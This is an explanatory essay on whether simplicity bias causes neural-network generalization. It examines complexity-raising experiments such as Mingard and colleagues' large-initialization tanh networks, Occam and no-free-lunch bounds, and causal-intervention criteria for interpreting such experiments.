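# Does simplicity itself make neural networks generalize? The evidence from experiments that push training towards complex solutions

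## The question, and what an experiment must do to answer it

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a neural network and its training procedure to fit data with simple functions when complex ones would fit equally well. A neural network is a program that uses many adjustable values, called weights, to turn inputs such as images into outputs such as labels. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step, usually with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step of SGD shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error on a small batch of examples. The number that measures this error is called the training loss.

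Modern networks often have far more weights than training examples. Under older statistical theory, a model this flexible should do badly on new examples because it can memorize its training examples, including their noise. Yet large networks usually generalize, meaning that they do well on data they have not seen, and many researchers think simplicity bias is the reason. Some have tested this idea with complexity-raising interventions. The researchers change the architecture (the arrangement of a network's units and layers), the starting weights, the data or the loss so that training ends at a more complex function, and they measure how much accuracy the network loses. But such a change can also affect the network in ways other than making its function more complex.

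### One training set, many functions

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studies a case small enough that the possible functions can be counted. The inputs are the 2^7 = 128 strings of seven bits, and a function assigns a 0 or a 1 to each. The network sees the correct labels for 64 inputs and then has to predict the other 64. The training labels place no logical constraint on the rest, since 2^64 functions (about 2 × 10^19) agree with all of them, one for every way of labelling the remaining inputs. A learner that picks among these functions at random does no better than chance on the inputs it hasn't seen.

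Networks do better than a coin flip when the target function, the true relation between inputs and labels, is simple. To measure simplicity, Mingard and colleagues wrote a function's 128 outputs as a string and estimated how far it compresses. Repetitive strings compress the most, so the functions that produce them count as simpler. They trained a ten-layer network from a thousand random starts and each time recorded the function it computed when it first fitted every training example. A function that fits every training example is called an interpolating solution. With starting weights in the ordinary range, the most common function was typically simpler than the target.

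Part of the explanation applies before training begins. When a network's weights are drawn at random, some functions come up far more often than others. These probabilities form the prior over functions. In this system, a function's probability falls roughly exponentially with its complexity: P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f)+b), where K(f) is the function's compressed length and a and b are constants. Complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones, but each is correspondingly less likely to be drawn.

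### Three claims that often travel together

A general explanation of why deep learning works, based on this result, relies on three separate claims: that networks find simple solutions, that simple solutions generalize better, and that they generalize better because they are simple.

There is a good deal of evidence that networks find simple solutions, but studies define "simple" differently. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, survey several versions. In some, networks learn roughly linear functions before non-linear ones, and in others they learn slowly varying components of the target before rapidly varying ones. In their own version, a network relies on the means and covariances of its inputs early in training, and only later on higher-order statistics.

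Whether simple solutions generalize better depends on the target. The no-free-lunch theorems show that every learner does equally badly when averaged over all possible targets, so simple solutions can only generalize better on the sorts of target that people actually set. They can also fail to do so on ordinary-looking data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which several features predict the label. One feature needs only a straight boundary to separate the classes, while the others need a boundary with several bends. When all the features predicted the label perfectly, trained networks used only the straight-boundary feature. They still did so after Shah and colleagues added noise that capped that feature at 95 percent accuracy, although the complex features still allowed 100 percent.

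It also matters which data accuracy is measured on. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new data of the same kind as the training data, and out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data of a different kind. Shortcut learning can produce high in-distribution accuracy but low out-of-distribution accuracy. An easy feature is a property of the input that a network picks up early in training, whether or not it is valid. It is a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions of use. Shah and colleagues give the example of telling white swans from bears by colour, which works for most pictures but fails when the bears are polar bears. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* points out that held-out test data will not expose such a rule if they share the quirks of the training set.

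However, a feature's simplicity does not determine whether it is spurious. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes conditions in which more data moves a network from a simple shortcut to a complex valid feature. It also describes conditions in which the complex feature is the unreliable one, and a smaller dataset keeps the network from relying on it. Suppressing the easiest features to prevent shortcut learning pushes a network towards more complex solutions. Whether this must reduce in-distribution accuracy depends on whether simplicity itself causes solutions to generalize.

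That claim has the weakest support of the three. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, divide the usual explanation into similar steps. Something must select among the interpolating solutions, so there is a bias. It is a further claim that the bias is towards simplicity, and another that it helps generalization. They know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual function to its generalization, and they suspect that the word "simplicity" has been used in place of one. If they are right, much of the evidence must come from experiments.

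### Why a correlation will not do

Suppose a researcher trains a thousand networks and finds that the simpler ones make fewer errors on new data. Simplicity may not be the cause, since something else could make networks both simpler and more accurate. In the same way, falling air pressure both lowers a barometer's needle and brings storms, so holding the needle up would not prevent a storm.

Experiments that push networks towards complex solutions can change other things too. Noisy labels force a network that fits them into a more complex function, but they also teach it wrong answers, so either could lower its test accuracy. A less obvious problem arises on any task with a simple target. Test accuracy measures agreement with the target, and a function that agrees with a simple target everywhere is itself simple. Simplicity and accuracy will therefore be correlated among trained networks,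 even if something other than simplicity brought some of them close to the target.

Research on flatness, which is roughly how little the training loss changes when the weights change slightly, faces the same difficulty. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) note in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that flatness measures often correlate with generalization, but researchers still dispute whether flatness causes any of it. Mingard and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier work on simplicity bias, including their own group's. Those studies could not change the strength of the bias much, so they could not rule out that some other property of the networks produced the good performance. Experiments that change the bias more are needed to test that possibility.

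### What a clean intervention requires

The philosopher James Woodward has spelled out what a manipulation must be like before its result counts as evidence of a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions from this account. Let I be the intervention, X the variable it sets and Y the outcome:

- I alone fixes the value of X and cuts X off from its usual causes.
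- I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X.
- Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- I leaves all other causes of Y as they were, apart from those that lie between X and Y.

To test whether the complexity of the learned function (X) affects test accuracy (Y), an experiment must use an intervention that changes X and affects Y only through X.

A drug trial without a placebo breaks the second condition. Patients given an inert pill may recover because they feel looked after, and researchers then wrongly credit the pill. Similarly, when someone scrambles a network's starting weights and its accuracy falls, the cause may be some other effect of the scrambling rather than added complexity. The third condition fails if, for example, the researcher applies the push mainly to networks with noisier training labels.

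No experiment on networks fully meets the condition that I alone must fix X, because researchers cannot set a network's complexity directly. They can only influence it through the weights, the data, the architecture or the loss, and the training examples still help determine which function the network learns. In practice, researchers can push training towards complex solutions and then measure how much the complexity changed.

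Woodward's framework also fixes what "the effect of complexity" means. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(K = k) stands for setting complexity K to the value k, as opposed to merely finding it there. The effect is then a difference,

accuracy under do(K = k₁) in circumstances B − accuracy under do(K = k₀) in circumstances B,

and B has to include the target, the size of the training set and the architecture. There is no reason to expect the same difference, or even the same sign, when B changes.

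### The cholesterol problem

Even an intervention with no side effects can mislead if the variable it changes combines things with different effects. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, illustrate this with a made-up study of total cholesterol, which is the sum of HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which causes it. In their example, each is either low or high, and the total is "medium" when exactly one is high.

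| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

In the imaginary population as a whole, the rate of heart disease is about 48 percent. If a doctor sets a person's total cholesterol to medium, the risk becomes 10 percent or 80 percent, depending on which kind of cholesterol the doctor raised, so the same instruction can protect people or harm them. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. Randomization doesn't solve the problem, because a trial of one particular drug would return one clear number, and nobody could tell from the data that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol could give the opposite result. In a second version of the example, Spirtes and Scheines change the probabilities so that both routes to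 "medium" carry a 30 percent risk. The ambiguity then does no harm, at least for heart disease, and it makes sense to talk about "the effect of total cholesterol".

Complexity seems similar to total cholesterol, because a complexity measure reduces a function to one number that very different functions can share. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe mathematical work on simple models in which the learned function splits into a smooth part that makes the predictions and a spiky part that only fits the training points. The spikes add a great deal of complexity but barely change predictions on new inputs. Spreading the same amount of irregularity over the regions where new inputs fall should cause errors, while placing it exactly where the target has a sharp jump should improve accuracy.

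*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that a single measure of complexity is not enough to explain a network's accuracy. Teney and colleagues measured complexity as total variation, which is how much a network's output moves up and down along straight lines between training examples. They compared networks that used the standard activation function (the small non-linear step inside each unit) with networks that used activation functions optimized for the task. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, the two groups reached different accuracies at the same measured complexity. They conclude that optimizing the activation functions had altered aspects of the networks' bias that total variation does not capture.

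A better measure of simplicity might help, but researchers have not agreed on what it should measure. Description length depends on the encoding, since, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, the same function can have a short description in one encoding and a long one in another. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) calls for a measure that applies across tasks and architectures, can be computed for large trained models, and can be optimized during training. These requirements are sensible, but a measure could meet all of them and still give the same score to an accurate function and a useless one.

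The practical remedy is to raise complexity to the same measured level using several very different methods. If they all reduce accuracy by about the same amount, complexity behaves like cholesterol in the harmless version of the example. If the reductions differ widely, no single experiment has measured "the" effect of complexity, however careful it was.

### The rival routes

The experiment is meant to test whether the intervention raises complexity and whether that added complexity lowers test accuracy. But the intervention may also affect test accuracy in three ways that don't involve complexity. A fourth problem is that the variable linking the intervention to test accuracy may be something other than complexity.

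The first bypass is harder optimization. The change may make the loss more difficult to reduce, so that SGD stops at a worse fit or needs many more steps to reach a good one. Researchers can detect this from the training loss and the number of steps. A common safeguard is to compare only networks that fit the training set perfectly. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) did this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, training on two standard image datasets until accuracy on the training images first reached 100 percent. This rules out differences in training accuracy, but two networks that both reach 100 percent can still differ in their loss, in how long they took, and in how well the learning rate suited them.

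The change may make the network less trainable, leaving it less able to reduce its training loss on any task. Refinetti and colleagues cite work by Achille and others in which certain defects in the data early in training caused damage that later training could not reverse. An experiment can detect this by training the altered network on an unrelated task and checking whether it learns as fast as a freshly initialized one.

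The change may also alter effective capacity, the range of functions that training can reach in practice. The size of that range can matter however simple or complex its functions are. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that the classical guarantees of generalization apply equally to a small class made up entirely of complex functions. Experimenters can test for a change in capacity by comparing how many randomly assigned labels the altered and unaltered networks can each memorize on the same training budget. Ordinary networks memorize such labels almost perfectly, so the test needs enough examples, or few enough training steps, for a difference to show.

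Finally, the intervention may raise both the measured complexity and some unmeasured property that actually causes the worse generalization. One sign of this is that networks with equal complexity scores differ in accuracy, as those trained on house numbers do. Another is that the result disappears when the researcher swaps one reasonable complexity measure for another.

Varying the target helps test several of these routes at once. A network whose training is broken should do badly on simple and complex targets alike. If the harm comes from a mismatch in complexity, the drop in performance should be greatest on simple targets and shrink as the target grows more complex, and on some targets the altered network should outperform the ordinary one. Targets with almost no pattern can't distinguish these explanations, because every network does poorly on them and the gap closes whatever its cause.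 The informative targets are complex enough to put the ordinary network at a disadvantage but regular enough for some network to learn.

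## What theory says about simple solutions and test error

The Occam bound, from statistical learning theory, is the closest thing to a theorem linking simplicity with generalization. It gives an upper limit on the test error of an interpolating solution, and the limit is lower for solutions with shorter descriptions. The proof is only a few lines long, and simplicity plays very little part in it.

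### The Occam bound

Suppose a researcher writes down a list of candidate functions, H, before seeing any data. The list contains |H| functions. The researcher then collects m labelled examples at random from the same source as the test examples, and keeps any function on the list that labels all m correctly.

The danger is that a bad function passes by luck. Call a function bad if its error rate on new examples is above ε. It labels a random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets all m right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The list holds at most |H| bad functions, so the chance that any of them passes is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ, the risk of being misled that the researcher will accept, and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function on the list that fits all the training examples has

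test error ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / m.

If m = 1000 and δ = 0.05, the ceiling on test error for functions describable in at most 100 bits is about 0.07. There are about 2^101 strings of that length or shorter, so there are at most about 2^101 such functions. The natural logarithm of 2^101 is about 70 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, which gives 73/1000. For functions describable in at most 500 bits, the ceiling is about 0.35. Each extra bit adds about 0.0007, and beyond roughly 715 bits the ceiling passes 0.5, the error rate of a coin flip.

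A network with a million weights, stored at 32 bits each, takes up 32 million bits. The formula then puts its error rate below about 22,000, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound can help explain why large networks generalize only if the functions they learn can be described in far fewer bits than their weights take up. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that many trained networks do compress this well. Their version of the bound also covers functions that make some training errors, but it is looser. With 1000 examples and a 100-bit function, it allows the test error to exceed the training error by up to 0.19.

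These figures are upper limits on test error, so a 500-bit function that happens to equal the target still has no test error. Pushing a network from a 100-bit function to a 500-bit one weakens the guarantee, but the bound doesn't imply that test error will rise.

The error does follow the formula for a learner with no bias towards particular functions. Mingard and colleagues built such a learner for functions on seven-bit strings. It sampled at random from the functions that fitted 100 training examples and whose complexity did not exceed a cap. When the cap was below the target's complexity, the learner typically could not fit the training data. Its error was lowest when the cap equalled the target's complexity, and rose linearly as the cap increased beyond that. An ordinary network's error hardly changed when the cap was varied in the same way, because its prior over functions already makes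 complex functions unlikely.

The straight line may not show the effect of complexity alone. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit, so raising the complexity cap also added many wrong functions to the draw. The experiment can't separate the effect of the chosen function's complexity from the effect of having more functions to choose from.

### The bound holds for any code

The proof can separate them. A more general version of the bound gives each function h a weight P(h), fixed before anyone sees the data, with all the weights adding up to at most 1. If h gets a share δP(h) of the total risk δ, the same steps lead to

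test error of h ≤ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / m.

One way to set the weights is to use a code and give a function with an L-bit codeword the weight 2^(−L). These weights add up to at most 1 as long as no codeword is the beginning of another, and the proof uses no other property of the code. Suppose someone swaps two codewords, so that an intricate function now has 100 bits and a straight line has 500. The bound still holds, but if both functions fit the data, the ceiling on test error is now 0.07 for the intricate function and 0.35 for the straight line.

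The strange code's strong guarantee for the intricate function is useful only when that function fits the training examples. If the target is a straight line, the intricate function will almost never fit 1000 examples, and the learner has to fall back on functions with long codewords and weak guarantees. If the target is the intricate function, the strange code is better. The learner with the best guarantee is the one whose prior puts the most weight on the target, whether the target is simple or complex.

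Cosma Shalizi illustrates this with a deliberately convoluted example in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010). He numbers all possible classification rules and considers only those whose number is m^(m^m) for some prime m up to the number of data points. Most of these numbers are enormous, so the rules are long. But with 1000 data points the list has only 168 rules, one for each prime up to 1000. At δ = 0.05, any rule on the list that fits the data therefore has a test error below about 0.008, a ninth of the upper bound for 100-bit functions.

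The guarantee stays the same if we instead draw 168 very long rules at random before collecting the data. This avoids the objection that the original rules are not really complex because "m^(m^m)" is a short description of each one.

Simplicity plays a role in these proofs because there are few short descriptions, so any class of functions with short descriptions must be small. But a small class doesn't have to contain simple functions, as Judea Pearl noticed in 1978. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor: The core argument* (Sterkenburg, 2023) quotes his remark that the role of simplicity in such proofs was "only incidental". An arbitrary set with the same number of functions would have given identical results.

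### Does the bound justify Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the principle that one should prefer simpler hypotheses. In 1987, Anselm Blumer and three colleagues gave its name to a theorem relating simplicity to test error. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) writes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that such a theorem comes "closer than one might have thought possible" to a mathematical justification of the razor, at least if the razor means preferring hypotheses with shorter descriptions.

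The philosopher Daniel Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, disagrees. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the framework to which the theorem belongs.) Herrmann proves a very similar theorem for a learner that considers only the most complex hypotheses. This learner needs no more data, because it considers the same number of hypotheses. If the original theorem supports Occam's razor, then by the same reasoning this one supports an "Anti-Occam's Razor". In a conference abstract on the same argument, Herrmann explains that learning works when the set of candidates is small enough and contains something close to the target. The second condition is an unstated assumption, and the argument depends mostly on it.

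Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, defend the theorem against parts of this criticism. They first reply that no hypotheses are the most complex, because one can always describe the same function at greater length. Shalizi doubts that this reply is fair. Herrmann's algorithms depend on the choice of representation, but so do the original ones.

Their second reply is stronger. Description length starts at zero, so a learner can begin with the shortest descriptions and raise the limit until something fits, and it will eventually reach the target. A learner that starts from an arbitrary small set has no such guarantee unless it already knows something about the target. This is a reason to search from short descriptions to long ones when the learner knows nothing about the target, but it doesn't show that targets have short descriptions. The longer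 the target's description, the more examples the search needs.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis still accept Herrmann's conclusion that the theorem gives no reason to think a simpler hypothesis is more likely to be accurate. They defend the preference for simplicity as a practical way to organize the search. This concession is notable because Louis also worked on the experiments by Mingard and colleagues and has long argued that simplicity bias explains the success of deep learning.

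Sterkenburg defends a qualified version of Occam's razor, in which simplicity is a property of a class of functions rather than of a single function. The measure of simplicity is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible labelling. When a class has a low VC dimension, a learner that picks the function with the fewest training errors will probably do almost as well on new data as the best function in the class. Anyone who wants that guarantee therefore has a reason to choose a simple class.

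However, the best function in the class may still be poor. If a class contains only one function, training is guaranteed to pick the best one, even if it predicts badly. The VC dimension also does not follow ordinary ideas of simplicity. The class of curves sin(αx) has a single adjustable number, α, but its VC dimension is infinite, because there are arbitrarily large sets of inputs for which α can be chosen to produce any labelling.

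Sterkenburg's sequel, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor: Regularization* (2026), extends the defence to regularization, which accepts a slightly worse fit in exchange for a simpler function. Sterkenburg argues that ranking classes from simple to complex is a good bet even for someone who doesn't believe that the target is simple. One example has 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. Ranking them roughly halves the guaranteed margin of error if the best function is already in the 25th class, and increases it by about 2 percent if that function first appears in the 100th.

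This is a good argument for ranking small classes ahead of large ones, but it doesn't favour smooth functions over wiggly ones, because the researcher decides which functions go into the small classes. Sterkenburg accepts that the theory gives no reason to prefer a straight line to a quadratic curve when both fit equally well. He also leaves open whether the argument applies to networks that fit their training data perfectly without explicit regularization, the kind at issue here. So neither side of the dispute provides the missing theorem about individual functions.

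### No free lunch, and the reply from real data

The no-free-lunch theorems imply that no learner can have a prior that matches every target. In the version that David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, every learner gets 50 percent of unseen examples right when averaged uniformly over all two-class problems. For example, of the seven-bit functions that fit a given set of training labels, exactly half assign a 0 to any given unseen input and half assign a 1, so no way of guessing beats another on average.

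Goldblum and colleagues reply that the theorem averages over problems that don't arise in practice. Almost all possible labellings have no pattern, since at most one string in about 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. A uniform average over labellings is therefore in effect an average over random noise. They prove that on random labels, no classifier of limited size can do much better than chance once the dataset is large enough.

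They tested whether real labels are like this by using trained networks to compress them. If a network predicts the labels well, storing the network and the corrections to its predictions can take fewer bits than storing the labels themselves. On most of the tables of data they tried, and on two standard image datasets, the total was well below the number of bits needed to list the labels, even including the network and the decoding program. They also rearranged tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into the shape of images, and gave them to networks designed for pictures. Occam-type bounds still accounted for most of the networks' accuracy, although the data had no spatial structure.

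This is strong evidence that real tasks are not random, and it makes a preference for compressible functions reasonable. It does not show that the simplest function that fits the training set is the best one. Many compressible functions can fit the same training set, and the target may be one with a longer description, as seems to be the case on some real tasks. The compressors were also neural networks, so the result shows that functions networks can represent compactly fit the labels well. A different measure of complexity might rank those functions differently.

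How strongly to favour simple functions depends on the amount of data. Marty and colleagues score a function by the number of bits needed to describe it, plus the number it wastes per label multiplied by the number of examples. Suppose a complex function takes 400 more bits to describe than a simple one but wastes half a bit less per label. The simple function scores better with fewer than 800 examples, and the complex one scores better with more. Keinath-Esmail and Louis see the remaining question as one about the world, namely why the data people care about are so simple.

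### A case with no optimization in it

A toy case suggests that even if an experimenter could make a learned function more complex with no side effects on training, the loss of accuracy would not measure the effect of complexity. The case involves no training, so neither harder optimization nor lost trainability can affect the result.

The training inputs are the whole numbers and the target is y = x. The learner returns x + a·sin(πkx), where a is the height of the wiggle and the positive whole number k sets how fast it oscillates. The sine is zero at all whole numbers, so the training error is always zero. The test inputs are spread evenly over the gaps between them, where the error is a·sin(πkx). The square of the sine averages one half, so the mean squared test error is a²/2.

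We can measure complexity by the mean squared slope. The slope at x is 1 + aπk·cos(πkx). The cosine averages zero and its square averages one half, so the mean squared slope is 1 + a²π²k²/2.

| Height a | Frequency k | Mean squared slope | Mean squared test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 20.7 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1 | 20.7 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 20.7 | 0.0002 |

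Three experimenters could each start from the function in the second row, make it about 17 times as complex as measured by its slope, and get different results. Raising the frequency k from 1 to 10 leaves the error unchanged. Raising the height a from 0.2 to 2 makes the error a hundred times as large. Making the wiggle lower but much faster reduces the error. All three experiments would be sound, but their results differ because the slope depends on both the height and the frequency of the wiggle, and only the height affects the error.

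A measure based on the wiggle's height alone would track the error perfectly, but only because the target is a straight line. If the target were x + 0.2·sin(πx), the training data would be exactly the same, because this wiggle is also zero at the whole numbers. But the simple answer, y = x, would then have an error of 0.02, and the curve with a = 0.2 and k = 1 would have none. The training data can't determine which target is the true one, so the choice has to depend on the learner's prior.

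The toy case is artificial in that its learner returns the same curve every time, while a network pushed towards complexity may return a different function from each random start. Experimenters can check for this difference by comparing separate runs. If the error comes from having many wrong candidate functions, as with the capped learner of Mingard and colleagues, the runs should disagree on new inputs, and averaging their predictions should recover some accuracy. If every run adds the same wrong wiggle, the runs will agree and averaging won't help.

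The second target also complicates the plan of testing altered networks on complex targets. This target is more complex than the first, and the curve with a = 0.2 and k = 10 is much more complex than y = x, but the curve's error is 0.04, twice that of the straight line. The curve's error is larger because it includes both the curve's own wiggle and the target's different wiggle, which the curve misses. So when an altered network does badly on both a simple target and a complex one, its training may be broken, or it may have the wrong kind of complexity for both.

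## Experiments that weaken the architecture's preference for simple functions

Simplicity bias is hard to weaken in most modern networks. These networks usually use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), an activation function that replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In ReLU networks, the prior over functions barely changes when the starting weights grow. Mingard and colleagues therefore used tanh, an S-shaped activation function that levels off at −1 and 1. The prior of a tanh network depends heavily on σ_w, the spread of the random starting weights.

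When σ_w is small, each layer brings different inputs closer together. Above a threshold, the network enters the chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer and two nearly identical inputs can end up with unrelated outputs. Larger starting weights and extra layers both make the network more chaotic.

For the seven-bit strings, Mingard and colleagues raised σ_w from 1 to 8 in a network with ten layers of 40 units. They drew 100 million sets of random weights and counted how often each function came up. The bias towards compressible functions weakened as σ_w rose. They then trained networks with σ_w = 1, an ordinary value, and σ_w = 8 to fit 64 of the 128 inputs, and compared the results.

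On simple targets, the networks with σ_w = 8 generalized considerably worse than those with σ_w = 1. They typically found functions more complex than the target, while the networks with σ_w = 1 typically found simpler ones. The gap in generalization shrank as the targets became more complex, and both generalized poorly on very complex targets.

### Why a slightly weaker bias costs so much

Even with σ_w = 8, the network is strongly biased towards simplicity. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions are about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. This bias is still too weak to offset the greater number of complex functions.

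Suppose the prior probability of a function with complexity K is proportional to 2^(−aK), where a measures the strength of the bias towards simple functions. There are about 2^K functions with that complexity, so their combined probability is proportional to 2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K). If a = 1, the two factors cancel, and random weights are as likely to produce a simple function as a complex one. The measurements at σ_w = 1 came close to this. If a is below 1, the combined probability grows exponentially with K. At σ_w = 8, random weights mostly produced complex functions.

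A rough calculation shows what this does to a trained network. Nearly all of the 2^128 possible functions have a complexity close to 128 bits, and 2^(128−m) functions agree with any given set of m training labels. The complex functions that fit therefore have a combined prior proportional to 2^(128−m) × 2^(−128a). The target has a prior proportional to 2^(−aK). Dividing the second by the first gives the odds on the target:

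2^(a(128−K) − (128−m)).

With 64 training examples, the odds are as follows.

| Strength of bias a | Odds on a 50-bit target | Odds on a 100-bit target |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16,000 to 1 | 1 to 7 × 10^10 |
| 0.9 | 70 to 1 | 1 to 5 × 10^11 |
| 0.8 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 × 10^12 |
| 0.7 | 1 to 700 | 1 to 2 × 10^13 |

On this simplified scale, the estimate of 10^25 corresponds to *a* ≈ 0.7. Weakening the bias from *a* = 1.0 to 0.7 turns near-certain success on the 50-bit target into near-certain failure. The 100-bit target has almost no chance of success at either value, which is why the gap between the networks closes.

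More data can make up for a weaker bias. With 100 examples, the odds are about 100 million to 1 in favour of a learner with a = 0.7 finding the 50-bit target. Mingard and colleagues saw the same tendency when they repeated the experiment with a different loss function, where extra examples helped the networks with σ_w = 4 and σ_w = 8 more than those with σ_w = 1.

### Predicting what training finds

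The calculation assumes that training picks functions in proportion to their prior probability among those that fit. Mingard and colleagues tested this assumption with Bayes' rule:

P(f | S) = P(S | f) P(f) / P(S).

The posterior, P(f | S), is the probability of ending at function f given the training set S. P(f) is the prior. The likelihood, P(S | f), is 1 if f fits every training example and 0 otherwise. P(S) is the combined prior probability of all the functions that fit. The likelihood of a function with error rate ε, averaged over training sets of size m, is about (1 − ε)^m. For example, a function that gets a tenth of all inputs wrong fits all 64 of 64 independently drawn examples about once in 850 tries.

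There are too many functions to apply the rule to each one, so Mingard and colleagues grouped them by complexity. At each level, they averaged the likelihood of the five most accurate functions and multiplied that average by the probability that random weights produce a function of that complexity. They compared the resulting distribution with the complexities of the functions that a thousand trained networks learned. The two distributions agreed closely at both values of σ_w, for several targets and training set sizes. Averaging one or fifty functions per level instead of five made little difference.

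A calculation that leaves out SGD predicts the complexity of the functions that networks with large starting weights learn. This is good evidence that large starting weights don't harm generalization mainly by making optimization harder, because if they did, the calculation should not work. However, it doesn't predict test error, and it requires knowing the target in advance.

### Capacity or preference

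Another possibility is that σ_w changes the network's effective capacity. It does not change which functions the network can represent, because a network of this size can represent every function on seven-bit strings.

The complexity cap addresses part of this problem. Mingard and colleagues applied it by training 5,000 networks and discarding every learned function above the cap. Raising the cap lets in more functions but does not alter the network's relative preference among those already allowed. The ordinary network's error hardly changed as the cap rose, so the network's preferences, rather than a limited range of functions, kept its error from rising. The network with σ_w = 8 lacked this protection, and its errors could be as large as those of a learner that chose at random among the functions under the cap.

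The most informative comparison would be between networks with different σ_w that learned equally complex functions. If complexity determines accuracy, these networks should be about equally accurate. The cap did not allow this comparison, because in 10,000 runs the network with σ_w = 8 found no solutions with a complexity below about 70, and the one with σ_w = 1 found none above it.

The cap also leaves a deeper confound, because raising σ_w both makes the typical function more complex and spreads the prior over vastly more functions. Spreading the prior increases effective capacity, which is enough by itself to weaken the guarantees of learning theory. Mingard and colleagues use a bound in which the expected test error is at most roughly ln(1/P(S))/m, ignoring smaller terms. Like the bound for arbitrary codes, it depends on prior probability and not on complexity. To separate the two changes,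 an experiment would need a prior concentrated on complex functions, which raising σ_w does not produce.

Some results on five-bit strings suggest that the ordinary network's preference does not quite match simplicity as measured by compression. Mingard and colleagues trained on 16 of the 32 possible inputs. One target had the outputs 0011 repeated eight times, which copies one of the input bits, and the network with σ_w = 1 learned it well. Another had the outputs 1001 repeated eight times, so that the answer is 1 when the last two input bits are equal. This target also compresses well, but it never came up in 100 million random draws, and the network did not generalize nearly as well on it.

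The network did worse than chance on the parity function, which depends on whether the input has an odd or even number of ones. But it learned both parity and the repeated 1001 pattern when trained on 100 examples of seven-bit strings.

To generalize well from few examples, the network therefore needed a target with a high probability under its own prior as well as a high compression score. For most targets in the seven-bit experiments, the two were high or low together, so those experiments could not separate their effects.

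### Digits and photographs

Mingard and colleagues repeated the experiment with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. The networks had two to ten layers of 200 units. Each network fitted its whole training set of 1,000 digits or 5,000 photographs. Test error rose with both σ_w and depth.

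There are too many possible functions on images to list, so complexity was measured there by the critical sample ratio, the share of inputs with a close neighbour that the network labels differently. The ratio is high when many inputs lie near a boundary between classes. Random networks with σ_w = 2 had much higher ratios than those with σ_w = 1.

Mingard and colleagues varied the complexity of the target by randomizing 25 or 50 percent of the digits' training labels. As in the seven-bit experiment, the more strongly biased networks did much better than the less biased ones when the labels were correct, and their lead shrank as the share of random labels grew.

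This is weaker evidence than the seven-bit result, because the network also learns wrong answers from random labels, and almost any gap would shrink once noise accounts for much of the error. The image systems are also too large for the likelihood to be calculated, so Mingard and colleagues have no separate prediction of what training should find and rely on the resemblance to the smaller system.

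They also limit their claim to why such flexible networks generalize at all, and treat the differences of a few percent that engineers get by tuning a network as a separate question.

### What fails in the chaotic regime

Large starting weights can disrupt training, which would lower accuracy independently of complexity. SGD computes weight updates by passing gradients back through the layers, and each layer multiplies the squared gradient by a factor called χ₁. When χ₁ is above 1, the regime is chaotic and the gradients grow at every layer. For a very wide tanh network with σ_w = 8, the standard formula gives a χ₁ of about 4.5, so the gradient itself would grow nearly 1,800-fold over ten layers. A learning rate (the size of SGD's steps) that suits σ_w = 1 could then be far too large.

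*Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz, 2019) works out whether such networks fail to train or fail to generalize. Its theory covers networks so wide that a fixed table of numbers, the neural tangent kernel Θ, describes their training. The entry Θ(x, x′) is how much the output for input x changes when a training step corrects the output for input x′.

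In the chaotic regime, the effect of a training step on its own example, Θ(x, x), grows exponentially with depth, while its effect on any other input stays bounded. Suppose the effect on the example doubles with each layer (χ₁ = 2) and the effect on other inputs is 1. After ten layers, the effect on the example is about 1,000, so a step that moves the output for one training image by 1 moves the output for a different image by only about 0.001. The network can memorize every example and learn almost nothing about the images in between. Xiao and colleagues compare it to a hash function, which sends similar inputs to unrelated outputs.

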